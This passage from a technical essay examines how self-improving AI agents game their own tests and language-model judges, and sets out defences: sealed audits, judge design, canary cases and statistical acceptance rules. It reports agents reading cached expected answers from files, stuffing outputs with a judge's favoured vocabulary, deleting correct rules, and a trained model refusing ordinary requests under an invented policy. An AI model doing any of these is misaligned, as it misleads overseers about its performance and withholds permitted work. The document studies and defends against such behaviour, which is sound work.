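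Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a *failure to discover*, the agent never finds a good program, but its tests already pass, so it has no reason to keep looking. In a *failure to retain*, it finds a good program and later edits it away, while its tests change to contain the same mistakes as the new program. One DeepSeek run on Breakout passed nearly all of its own tests throughout, while its real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2.

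A rule for choosing between incumbent and candidate can prevent only the second kind of failure. Discovery needs feedback that shows what is wrong. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), the blog post that introduced this way of improving programs, describes a coding agent that did get the real game score. It raised a Breakout program's score from 387 to 507, 839 and then 864, the maximum. At 387, the program returned the ball reliably but had sent it into a loop that hit no new bricks. The program would have passed a test of whether the paddle meets the ball. Because the score had stalled, the agent studied a video of the game, found the loop, and added a rule that shifts the aiming point when the program hasn't scored for a while.

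The two studies differ in model, budget and tools, so the gap between 864 and 19.1 does not measure the value of real feedback. Weng also warns that a program can learn to exploit a test that is too narrow.

### Why stricter tests did not help

One remedy is to stop the agent from weakening its tests. Guo and colleagues tried two rules for this on Breakout with six of the models, three runs each. The "monotone" rule allowed only edits that made the tests stricter. The "discriminative" rule required the candidate to beat a trivial program on the agent's own tests.

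Neither the monotone rule nor the discriminative rule raised the average real score, which was 9.1 with no protection, 7.3 with the monotone rule and 6.1 with the discriminative rule. Each rule lowered the scores of four of the six models. Much of the decline comes from one model, Doubao, whose scores varied enormously between runs, so it would be rash to conclude that the rules do harm.

Both rules do little good because neither compares the candidate with the incumbent under conditions that the agent did not choose. In the refund example, ten more tests with a 60-day deadline would make the test suite stricter but no more accurate. A Breakout program that has dropped from 18 points to 8 can still beat a trivial program.

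The same weakness appears in engineering software. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), agents wrote finite element code, which calculates how structures bend and vibrate. The paper examines 249 runs in which an agent submitted code that failed an independent check. In 73.1% of these runs, the agent's tests covered too few of the required situations, and in 28.5% the tests shared an error with the code. In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which code can pass while computing the wrong thing. Because the sample includes only failed runs, these percentages don't measure how often self-testing fails.

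### A limit on what self-written tests can prove

There is also a mathematical limit on any gate, meaning any rule that accepts or rejects candidates using only the evidence available to the agent. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and β the chance that it accepts one that is worse. Guo and colleagues state that

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Here TV is the total variation distance between the evidence from good candidates and the evidence from bad ones. It is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any observable result. TV is 0 when good and bad candidates are equally likely to produce each test result, and 1 when the results always distinguish them.

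The limit follows from the definition of TV. A gate accepts when the evidence falls within some set of results. Good candidates produce such results with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β, and TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities that any set can give. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove the general version and show that the limit can be reached. The gate that reaches it accepts whenever a good candidate is more likely than a bad one to produce the evidence.

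Suppose the results of the refund agent's self-written tests are the only evidence, with these probabilities:

| Test result | Candidate no worse | Candidate worse |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | 90% | 80% |
| One or two fail | 8% | 12% |
| More than two fail | 2% | 8% |

The largest difference is 10 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.1 and the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. The best gate accepts a candidate only when all tests pass, which wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates and wrongly accepts 80% of bad ones. If the shop accepts no more than 5% of bad candidates, it has to reject at least 85% of the good ones. Having another model reread the same results can't reduce the combined error below 90%.

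This limit depends entirely on TV, which Guo and colleagues did not estimate for their agents. They acknowledge that the limit does not show that an agent's own evidence is always uninformative or that their remedy is the only one. The same limit would apply to a human-written hidden test if good and bad candidates did equally well on it.

Some agent-written tests are quite informative. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check solutions to 222 tasks, then ran these checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions. The main score is the number of percentage points by which the sum of a checker's two error rates falls below 100%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.1, so its error rates added up to about 38%. The weakest scored 10.6.

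These models were checking solutions they had not written, so their mistakes were less likely to match those in the solutions. The errors also ran in the opposite direction from those in the Atari study. GPT-6 Astra's checkers failed to accept 32.6% of valid solutions but accepted only 5.4% of invalid ones. In one banking task, a checker rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup. The agent had tested the checker on a solution of its own that didn't use the lookup either.

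Selection could explain the difference. In a loop like Guo and colleagues', a test that rejects everything gives the agent a low self-score and a reason to rewrite it, while an overly lenient test gives a high score and is kept. Yin and colleagues' models wrote each checker once, with no self-score to influence the result.

### How the sealed audit works

Guo and colleagues' remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. It lets the agent keep its tests for debugging but bases the decision on a sealed audit, a fixed evaluation that the agent can neither write, see nor learn scores from. Each round has five steps:

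1. The agent submits a candidate, consisting of a new program and new tests. The system rejects it at once if it fails basic validity checks.
2. The new tests produce a self-score, which the system records for later analysis.
3. The system runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same hidden cases and averages the scores, giving *b* for the incumbent and *c* for the candidate. These cases appear neither in the agent's tests nor in the final evaluation of real performance.
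4. The system accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − δ. The slack, δ, is a fixed percentage of the incumbent's score or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger.
5. The agent learns only whether the system accepted the candidate. After a rejection, the next round starts again from the incumbent's program and the incumbent's tests.

The slack makes the gate less likely to reject good candidates because of noise. The fixed minimum matters when the incumbent scores close to zero, because a percentage of that score would allow almost no slack. Suppose the refund agent decides 80% of 200 hidden cases correctly and the slack is 5% of that score, or 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the gate will reject about 16% of candidates that are exactly as good as the incumbent and accept about 17% of those that are 8 points worse. These error rates add up to 33%, compared with 90% for the self-written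 tests above.

Small losses within the slack can add up, as they can with the margin on a protected dimension. If ten accepted candidates in a row each score 5% lower than the last, the score falls from 80 to 48. The shop can catch this decline by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version.

Each restriction on the agent blocks a different route to a false improvement. If the agent chose the cases, it could pick easy ones, and if it saw them, it could add special handling for them, as Codex did with the Quran verses. A numerical score would give it a new target to optimize. Restoring the old tests after a rejection keeps tests written to suit the rejected program from steering the next proposal towards the same mistake. Even accept-or-reject answers leak some information over enough queries, as a later section explains.

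### Results on Breakout and other games

The main Breakout experiment also included a gate that used the agent's own tests but, like SEAL, restored the old program and tests after a rejection. Another version of SEAL revealed the numerical audit scores to the agent. These are the average final scores over three runs:

| Model | No protection | Own tests with rollback | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
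|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

All six models did better with SEAL than with no protection. If SEAL made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 64 times. The size of the gain is much less certain. Doubao's best and worst runs with SEAL were 52 points apart, and Gemini is the only model whose published spreads rule out overlap between protected and unprotected runs.

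Revealing the audit scores never helped, and it lowered the average from 21.5 to 15.4. About 60% of that drop comes from Doubao, so the evidence for keeping the scores secret is weak, though consistent in direction. Even with the scores revealed, the audit worked better than no protection for five of the six models, so a team that can't keep its audit scores secret would probably still benefit from the audit.

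Guo and colleagues also tested four models with and without SEAL in three other games. They report that scores were higher with SEAL in nine of the twelve comparisons, equal in two and lower in one. The largest gains were DeepSeek's in MsPacman, from 204 to 1,092, and GPT-5.5's in SpaceInvaders, from 272 to 640. Both ties were in Pong, where DeepSeek and MiniMax lost every point with or without SEAL, which can't retain a good program if the agent never finds one.

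One of the nine wins is doubtful because the paper gives GPT-5.5's unprotected MsPacman score as 779 in one table and 879 in another. SEAL scored 801, so if 879 is right, SEAL did better in eight comparisons, equally well in two and worse in two.

### How much of the gain is rollback?

The main Breakout experiment did not give every condition the same number of proposals, so some of SEAL's advantage could have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller pilot with four models and equal numbers of proposals. The average final scores were 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the agent's own tests plus rollback, and 15.4 with SEAL.

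In this pilot, the agent's own tests plus rollback achieved about 80% of SEAL's gain. The best program found during a run averaged between 14 and 16 points in all three conditions. By the final round, the unprotected runs had lost an average of 6.9 points from that peak, while the other two conditions had lost 0.5 and 0.4. Most of SEAL's remaining 1.5-point advantage came from slightly better programs at the peak, which could be due to building on better incumbents or to luck.

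The main experiment suggests the opposite. Among the five models that completed both conditions, the agent's own tests plus rollback averaged 9.6, no better than the 9.8 with no protection, while SEAL averaged 21.6. Results for the same condition also differed widely between the two experiments. GPT-5.5 with its own tests and rollback scored 7.2 in one and 19.9 in the other, and MiniMax with SEAL scored 13.5 and 2.5. With differences this large and so few runs, we can't tell how much of the protection comes from the sealed audit and how much from rollback. Still, rollback adds little overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out.

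The audit can also favor a worse agent. In a longer DeepSeek run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. Those rejections probably prevented many bad replacements, but they also kept the harmful change in place, and the run ended only slightly above the unprotected run's 12.2.

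Part of the verifier-deployment gap may also come from the agents not knowing the real conditions, rather than from their control of the tests. They did not know about changes such as sticky actions, so their tests would have been unrepresentative even if somebody else had written them with the same knowledge. Guo and colleagues did not include a comparison in which an independent author with the same knowledge wrote the tests. Keeping the shop's audit cases hidden can't make up for unrealistic cases, so they have to resemble what customers actually send.

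### Getting useful feedback without opening the audit

A single pass-or-fail result protects the incumbent but gives the agent almost no information about how to improve. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a system that writes "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular task. One session of a model writes the skill. A separate session writes tests from the task description, the input files and the skill's output, without seeing the skill itself or the first session's reasoning, and explains any failures. Once those tests pass, a hidden test suite runs and returns only pass or fail.

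With Claude Opus 4.6, the full system solved 71.1% of 85 tasks. With only the hidden pass-or-fail signal, it solved 41.1%, about the same as the 42.4% it solved by reading the background documents and attempting each task directly. The two lower figures come from single runs, but a 30-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 71.1% figure is probably too high, because the same hidden tests provided the pass-or-fail signal and determined the final pass rate, two roles that Guo and colleagues kept separate.

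A separate test writer makes mistakes too. In one task, which asked for a planet's orbital period, the answer passed all 15 of the test writer's tests but only three of the four hidden checks. The test writer had allowed an error of 1%, while the hidden suite required five correct decimals. Two rounds later, the test writer's tests rejected a period of 3.24156 days because its own, less accurate estimate was 3.24158.

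Having separate agents write the code and the tests still seems worthwhile. In an experiment that Hamdi and colleagues describe as exploratory, this setup had an estimated 88.8% chance of succeeding on all three attempts at a task, compared with at most 78.8% for any single agent. They also found that the best model at writing code wrote valid tests only 49.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the best test writer, so the tester need not be the same model as the coder.

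The refund shop could let the proposer keep its own tests, have a second model write more tests from the returns policy, and reserve a sealed set of real customer messages for the final decision. Staff should record the self-score and the audit score side by side in every round, because in the DeepSeek run the self-score stayed near 100% while the audit score fell.

Before using a test that an agent wrote, the shop can also run it on replies that staff have already judged, including several correct ones that differ in wording and approach. A test that expects a refund on day 45 would then fail a reply that staff had marked as correct, and somebody would notice that the deadline was wrong. Iacob and colleagues check new evaluators in a similar way, against examples with known answers.

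## When a language model is the judge

The refund shop has a judge rate how clear each reply is, because no simple test can measure clarity. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise changes from one reading to the next, so averaging several ratings of the same reply reduces it. Bias is an error that the judge repeats, such as a liking for long replies, so averaging doesn't remove it. A loop can therefore raise its score by producing whatever the judge is biased towards.

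### Ten suites and twelve failures

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a September 2026 field report by the engineer Vansh Wahi, describes how this happened in working systems. Over several months, Wahi ran optimization loops in which a language model rewrote prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code quality ratings.

The loops used ten evaluation suites of 9 to 100 cases. In seven compliance suites, an agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke the rules, quote the offending words and explain the problem. Human reviewers had supplied all three answers, and a judge decided whether the agent's explanation matched the reviewer's. In two contract suites, a judge decided whether free-form output satisfied a written statement. In the last suite, the loop was improving the judge itself, which rated 54 directories of source code from 1 to 5.

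Wahi counts eleven failures but describes twelve, in four classes:

| Class | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | Leniency towards tidy-looking work; ranking trivial defects above serious ones; failing correct explanations with unusual wording; choosing a score before giving reasons |
| Harness and metric faults | Replacing unreadable output with a default rating; crashing on correct answers in a new format; failing correct quotations that left out boilerplate |
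| Wrong labels | A data bug that inverted labels; a case with an absurd expected answer |
| Reward hacking | Reading cached answers; copying the judge's favoured vocabulary; fitting the judge's prompt to a small calibration set |

In one example of leniency, the judge scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness although it leaked memory until it crashed, and a human expert scored it 1. When a contract contained an illegal 36-month term and a stray semicolon, the judge failed an agent for flagging the term instead of the semicolon.

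All the models came from one family, most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show how often.

### Four failures, step by step

In an early version of the code-rating loop, the optimizer replaced the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without the rating fields the parser required, so parsing failed and an error handler silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The original judge had given mostly 4s and 5s, which were too high, so a constant 3 came closer to the human ratings. The mean absolute error, or average distance from those ratings, fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the prompt without the rubric.

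By this measure, the original judge was already worse than always answering 3. The team could have found that out before starting the loop by calculating the error of a constant answer. Counting unreadable output as a failure would have stopped the promotion.

A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching for a certain string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. It mislabelled one agreement this way that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer traced the false alarm to the tax rules in the agent's prompt and deleted them, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

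A person grading from the same label would have made the same mistake, so a better judge would not have helped. Held-out cases with labels from the same program could contain the same error. Someone should therefore check the labels behind any edit that deletes a rule.

In early runs, agents had file tools and worked in folders that still contained earlier evaluation results. An agent that found its task ambiguous would list the folder, open a results file and find the expected answer. One wrote, "We will output this exact string." The contract-analysis agent passed all 47 cases. With the old results and the file tools removed, it passed 68.1%. On five other suites, agents scored 100% with access to the files and 35.3% to 88.9% without it. The lower scores may slightly understate what the agents can do without cheating, because some agents kept trying to call the missing tools until they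 ran out of time.

The judge that compared explanations gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimizer told the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. The two rates probably cover different cases, since no compliance suite has a number of cases that could produce both percentages. Some of the rise may also have come from sound explanations that the judge had been rejecting because they lacked a standard phrase.

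*I built a self-improving agent. It taught itself to cheat* (Alderson, 2026) describes a similar problem with a chat agent that answered questions about computer infrastructure. Within hours, the model that rewrote the agent's prompt began adding scoring criteria to it. The model had not seen the judge's prompt and had inferred the criteria from average scores and the judge's comments. Alderson told it to leave scoring criteria out, but later had to patch the loop again when it gamed questions about Kubernetes, a system for running software. Telling an agent what a good answer contains can also improve its answers, so without an independent measure of quality we can't tell how much of the gain was false.

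### Can better instructions fix the judge?

Wahi tried to bring the code judge closer to the reference ratings in six rounds:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
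| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Round six kept the rubric's wording and changed only the order of the judge's output. If a model writes its score before its reasons, the reasons can only justify a number it has already chosen. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore what the rubric says but can't avoid the order set for its output.

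Agreement rose from 23 directories to 28, but the original prompt had matched 25, so the gain over the original is three. Even if all five changed verdicts were improvements, five coin flips would all land the same way about one time in 16. The drop in mean error is somewhat better evidence of improvement.

The reference ratings are also a weak standard. Engineers rated 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. The final prompt reached 80% agreement on a set of 15, apparently the ones the engineers had rated, which implies about 41% agreement on the other 39. Either the prompt had overfitted the small set, or the model's ratings differed from those engineers would have given.

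Other studies partly support asking for reasons first. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation before the verdict, judges generally did worse on easy items. On hard items, weaker judges often did much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) found that the scoring format explained 97–99% of the variation in the structure of judges' scores, including how many levels of the scale they effectively used. But these structural measures don't show whether the scores are accurate, and one weak judge agreed less with the reference under every format.

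Rewriting the rubric can work better than it did for Wahi. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had model judges rate shop chatbots' conversations, which people had also rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. At intervals, a stronger model wrote twelve new rubrics. The system switched to the one that best matched recent human ratings, or kept the current rubric if none did better. In one set of tests, this reduced the judges' error by 27% to 33% compared with a fixed prompt.

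Just after the mix of conversations suddenly changed in those tests, the rewritten rubrics did anywhere from about as well as the fixed prompt to 12% worse, but they recovered by the end. Kleinkop and colleagues tried many rubrics at a time and started from an automatically generated prompt, which may have left more room for improvement. Wahi's four unsuccessful rounds therefore don't show that rubric changes are useless. Labelled examples may also help. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding them raised a judge's alignment with human scores from 0.80 to 0.86, but on only ten held-out questions.

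Wahi also proposes dividing the judge into four roles. One would list the facts, one would argue for the work, one would argue against it, and one would decide. A confirmed defect would cap the relevant score. For example, a critical resource leak would limit robustness to 2 out of 5. Nobody has tested this design. The cap would apply automatically, unlike the advice in rounds three and five, but a language model would still have to confirm the defect, and caps have the weaknesses described earlier.

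### What optimisation does to a good judge

A judge can agree closely with a trusted standard on existing answers and still fail when a model is trained to score well with it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained other models to score well with those judges.

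Every model trained against a judge that scored without reasoning ended up gaming it. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the gold standard's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a judge a rubric for each request raised its agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the models still gamed that judge.

A model can still fool judges that reason before scoring. With these judges, the gold standard's scores kept rising too, which suggested the problem was solved. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found one model refusing ordinary requests, inventing a policy that forbade them and adding a note that praised its own refusal. The gold-standard judge rewarded these refusals, even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to target them. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4.1 was the judge and preferred the model's creative writing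 to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. A second judge's approval is therefore weak evidence of quality, so the shop's staff need to read some of the winning replies.

Mathematics problems have known answers, which makes the damage easier to measure. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer school problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on what it accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The gap between them follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

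pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low, which left a lot of room for gaming. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only about 9 points. A judge is therefore riskier on cases the refund agent often gets wrong than on those it nearly always gets right.

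Selection alone had a similar effect. Picking the judge's favourite of 16 candidate programs for each coding problem widened the gap between the judge's approval and the real test results from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. An improvement loop that proposes many candidates and keeps the judge's favourite applies the same selection pressure.

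Adding judges did not solve this. After training, three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 65% of the wrong mathematics answers on average. They tended to accept the same plausible errors, so requiring all three to agree removed fewer errors than it would have if their mistakes had been independent.

Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one under review worked much better. On a sample of 128 problems, this reduced false acceptances from 72% to about 1%. Just telling the judge to recompute the answer left them at 72%. The method needs a judge that can solve the task. In the coding experiment, it reduced a mid-sized judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but made the smallest judge slightly worse.

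The refund shop could have its judge use the returns policy to write down the correct decision before reading the agent's reply. This would work for scoring correctness but not clarity, which has no single right answer to compare the reply with.

### Blind spots and weak rankings

A judge's bias can ruin results on one kind of question while the average score still looks normal. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to teach small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In one set of runs, a strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The trained model refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it answered 94% of these questions correctly, so training had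 not erased the answers.

Yue and Vance tested whether those twelve verdicts were the cause by changing only those verdicts in another set of runs. Refusals rose from 5% when the grader accepted all twelve answers to 90% when it rejected them all. A majority vote of five judges also rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. Overall accuracy and refusal rates were similar to those from an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random. If a judge wrongly rejects answers about gift card refunds, the shop's average could hide the problem in the same way, so the shop should report scores for each kind of request. Prompt rewriting may spread a judge's errors less than training does, but these experiments didn't test that.

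A judge can also be too imprecise to choose between versions of the same output. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model convert pictures of tables into web pages and revise each result seven times using a judge's criticism. A fixed formula then measured how similar each version was to the correct table. On 476 financial tables, average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and the judge's favourite of the eight versions was on average worse than the first. On 272 tables from other documents, choosing the judge's favourite achieved only 20% to 28% of the possible improvement.

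The judge gave equal scores to 49% of the pairs of different outputs in the first set and 38% in the second. Kim also cites a study by Landesberg, in which a judge's scores correlated reasonably well with quality overall (0.47), but using them to pick an answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the gain available from picking the best one. Scores can correlate with quality because they separate easy prompts from hard ones, which doesn't help a loop choose between two answers to the same prompt. Having the judge compare answers in pairs raised the share of the gain captured to 61% in Landesberg's study but did not help in Kim's.

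### When a judge was good enough

Some language-model judges are accurate enough to train against. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs, using a judge that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's score on real tests rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when the tests themselves supplied the reward. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. They did only one training run per judge.

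Random errors did surprisingly little harm in a separate experiment, in which Plesner and colleagues inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen 20% of the groups of attempts. The final score stayed within about one point of normal, though given the uncertainty, the loss could be as large as three points. Inverting a random share p of groups multiplies the average learning signal by 1 − 2p, so at 20% the signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. A persistent bias doesn't cancel out like this, and they did not test one.

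In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), prompts optimised with a Llama judge scored 4.68 on average, compared with 4.50 for prompts from a rival method. They still scored higher when judges from other model families graded the same outputs against reference answers. Unlike the shop's clarity judge, the judges in both studies had tests or reference answers to compare outputs with.

### Taking away the judge's final say

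Wahi's response was PROCTOR, an architecture that keeps the judge but limits its authority. It divides the loop into four roles. The Critic explains failures but may not suggest new text. The Optimizer drafts a change but can't test or apply it. The Teacher, a judge, reviews the change but can't write its own. Only the Orchestrator has tools, and it runs the evaluations and applies approved changes. The agent under test runs in an isolated environment without file tools or old results, so it can't reach cached answers.

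Each change goes through four steps:

1. Mechanical checks reject a change that adds more than one example or makes more than two edits, with a limit of five if the Critic has called for restructuring. They also reject instructions to open files, browse or run commands, and anything that breaks the prompt or changes its output format.
2. The Teacher checks whether the change is general, concise, well structured and possible to carry out.
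3. The Orchestrator applies the change, reruns the training cases and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.
4. The Orchestrator reads the overall pass rate on a frozen held-out set, but no individual failures. It gives a warning if the training score rises and the held-out score does not.

The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection. It handles questions that the mechanical checks can't answer, such as whether a rule would still be right if every test case changed. For the refund agent, a 30-day limit would pass if it came from the returns policy but fail if the Optimizer had guessed it from three failed cases, even if the wording were identical.

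These checks take very little compute. In one run, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluation used about 45 million.

PROCTOR still has gaps. SEAL, the sealed audit in the previous section, bases its decisions on hidden cases, whereas PROCTOR uses training cases whose failures the Critic has seen. PROCTOR's held-out set only produces warnings. A judge also produces the pass rate in the contract suites and the explanation score in the compliance suites. A preamble full of favoured vocabulary could pass every mechanical check and raise that score, so only the Teacher could stop it.

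The held-out sets were also small. In the largest suite, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. That held-out set had 19 cases, so its gain was equivalent to two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence of real improvement. Suites with fewer than 20 cases had no held-out set.

### Canary cases

PROCTOR's last safeguard came from an accident. One of the 47 contract-analysis cases wrongly required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. An agent that actually analyzed the contract would not give that answer, so when agents passed the case, Wahi knew they had read the expected answers.

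Wahi now plants such canary cases, and a perfect score on a suite that contains one triggers an investigation. The refund shop could write an ordinary question about a late parcel and set the expected answer to a random code that appears nowhere in the message or the policy. Even if nobody knows how, an agent that replies with the code must have found the expected answer somewhere.

It is safer to raise the alarm whenever an agent passes the canary, since a cheating agent might still fail some other case. The canary has to stay out of the failure reports, or the optimizer will see the expected answer and may add it to the prompt. A canary can't detect inverted labels or favoured vocabulary, and an agent that recognises a canary can fail it on purpose.

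### Thirteen rejections

Over about fifty iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The six drops in pass rate are weak evidence that the new safeguards work, because any loop that keeps only higher-scoring changes would have reversed them. The drops do show the Teacher's limits, since it had approved all six changes, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the mechanical check allowed only one.

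The placeholder case shouldn't count as an automatic rejection, because it is the same case as the gutted prompt, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught. The clearest successes are therefore the three forbidden instructions and the canary, but nobody knows how many bad changes got through.

The Teacher is also a judge, with the same weaknesses as the judges it was meant to keep in check. After a rejection, the Optimizer gets the Teacher's objections and can try again, up to three times. Because it retains the earlier objections, a change that passes on the third try may be an improvement or may only satisfy the Teacher better. The shop could log the attempt on which each change passed and check whether changes that passed on later attempts do worse on held-out cases.

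## Deciding which changes to keep

An acceptance rule determines whether a candidate replaces the current version. The simplest rule is to keep whichever scores higher. Even with good tests and an accurate judge, this rule often keeps changes that do nothing, because a score on a limited number of cases is partly luck.

### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose the refund agent would pass 70% of all the cases customers could send, and the shop tests it on 100 of them. Each result is a pass or a fail, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error of the measured pass rate, its typical distance from the true 70%, is therefore √(0.21/100), or about 4.6 percentage points.

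Now suppose the proposer writes 20 candidates that are all exactly this good, and the loop picks the one with the highest score. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will look about 8.6 points better than it is. This is the winner's curse, which Hu and Tang measured in real loops. Its size, in points, depends on how many candidates compete and how many cases they run on:

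| Cases | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| 400 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Luck also hides real improvements. If one of the 20 candidates is truly five points better than the rest, it gets the top score on a 100-case test only about one time in four.

The table assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, so it overstates the effect of luck when they all run on the same cases. An unusually hard set of cases then lowers every score and doesn't affect which candidate wins. If any two candidates get different results on only 10% of the cases, the best of 20 looks about 4.2 points better than it is, instead of 8.6.

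An agent with an inflated score isn't necessarily worse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches for the best settings of machine learning models, which, like self-improving agents, select by a validation score. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, but in the rest, pursuing a higher validation score led to a choice that performed worse on new data.

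### Asking more of the winner

The shop can require a candidate to beat the incumbent by a set margin. To keep the chance of accepting any of 20 worthless candidates at 5%, the margin has to be about 2.8 standard errors of the difference between the two scores. If the candidate and incumbent get different results on 10 of 100 cases, that standard error is √(0.1/100), or 3.2 points, and the margin is about 9 points. A candidate that is really five points better would then be rejected about nine times in ten.

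It is usually better to test the winner again on fresh cases. The shop picks a winner using 100 cases, then runs it and the incumbent on 400 new ones. The winner's luck in the first stage doesn't carry over, so a margin of 2.6 points rejects a winner that is no better than the incumbent 95% of the time and accepts a five-point improvement about 94% of the time. This takes 2,800 runs, compared with 8,400 for running all 20 candidates and the incumbent on 400 cases. The larger test would also need a 4.4-point margin, which would reject a five-point improvement about a third of the time. The two-stage test only works if the better candidate wins the first stage, so the shop might send the top three through and raise the margin a little.

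Repeated runs average out a different kind of luck, since a language model can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose the agent passes half of the cases 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Running 100 cases five times each lowers the standard error from 4.6 to 2.7 points. Running 500 different cases once each lowers it to 2.0, which is as low as unlimited repeats of the same 100 could get. New cases therefore improve an estimate of the pass rate more than repeats do. Repeats are more useful when comparing two candidates on the same cases than when estimating a single pass rate, because much of the luck in the choice of cases cancels out.

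### How a held-out set wears out

A loop that checks one winning change an hour on 400 new messages needs 9,600 messages a day, so most teams will run out of new messages and reuse the same held-out set repeatedly.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger using random data. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled them by coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They split the examples evenly into a training set and a holdout. They then kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard error in each, and let 500 of them vote on the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout.

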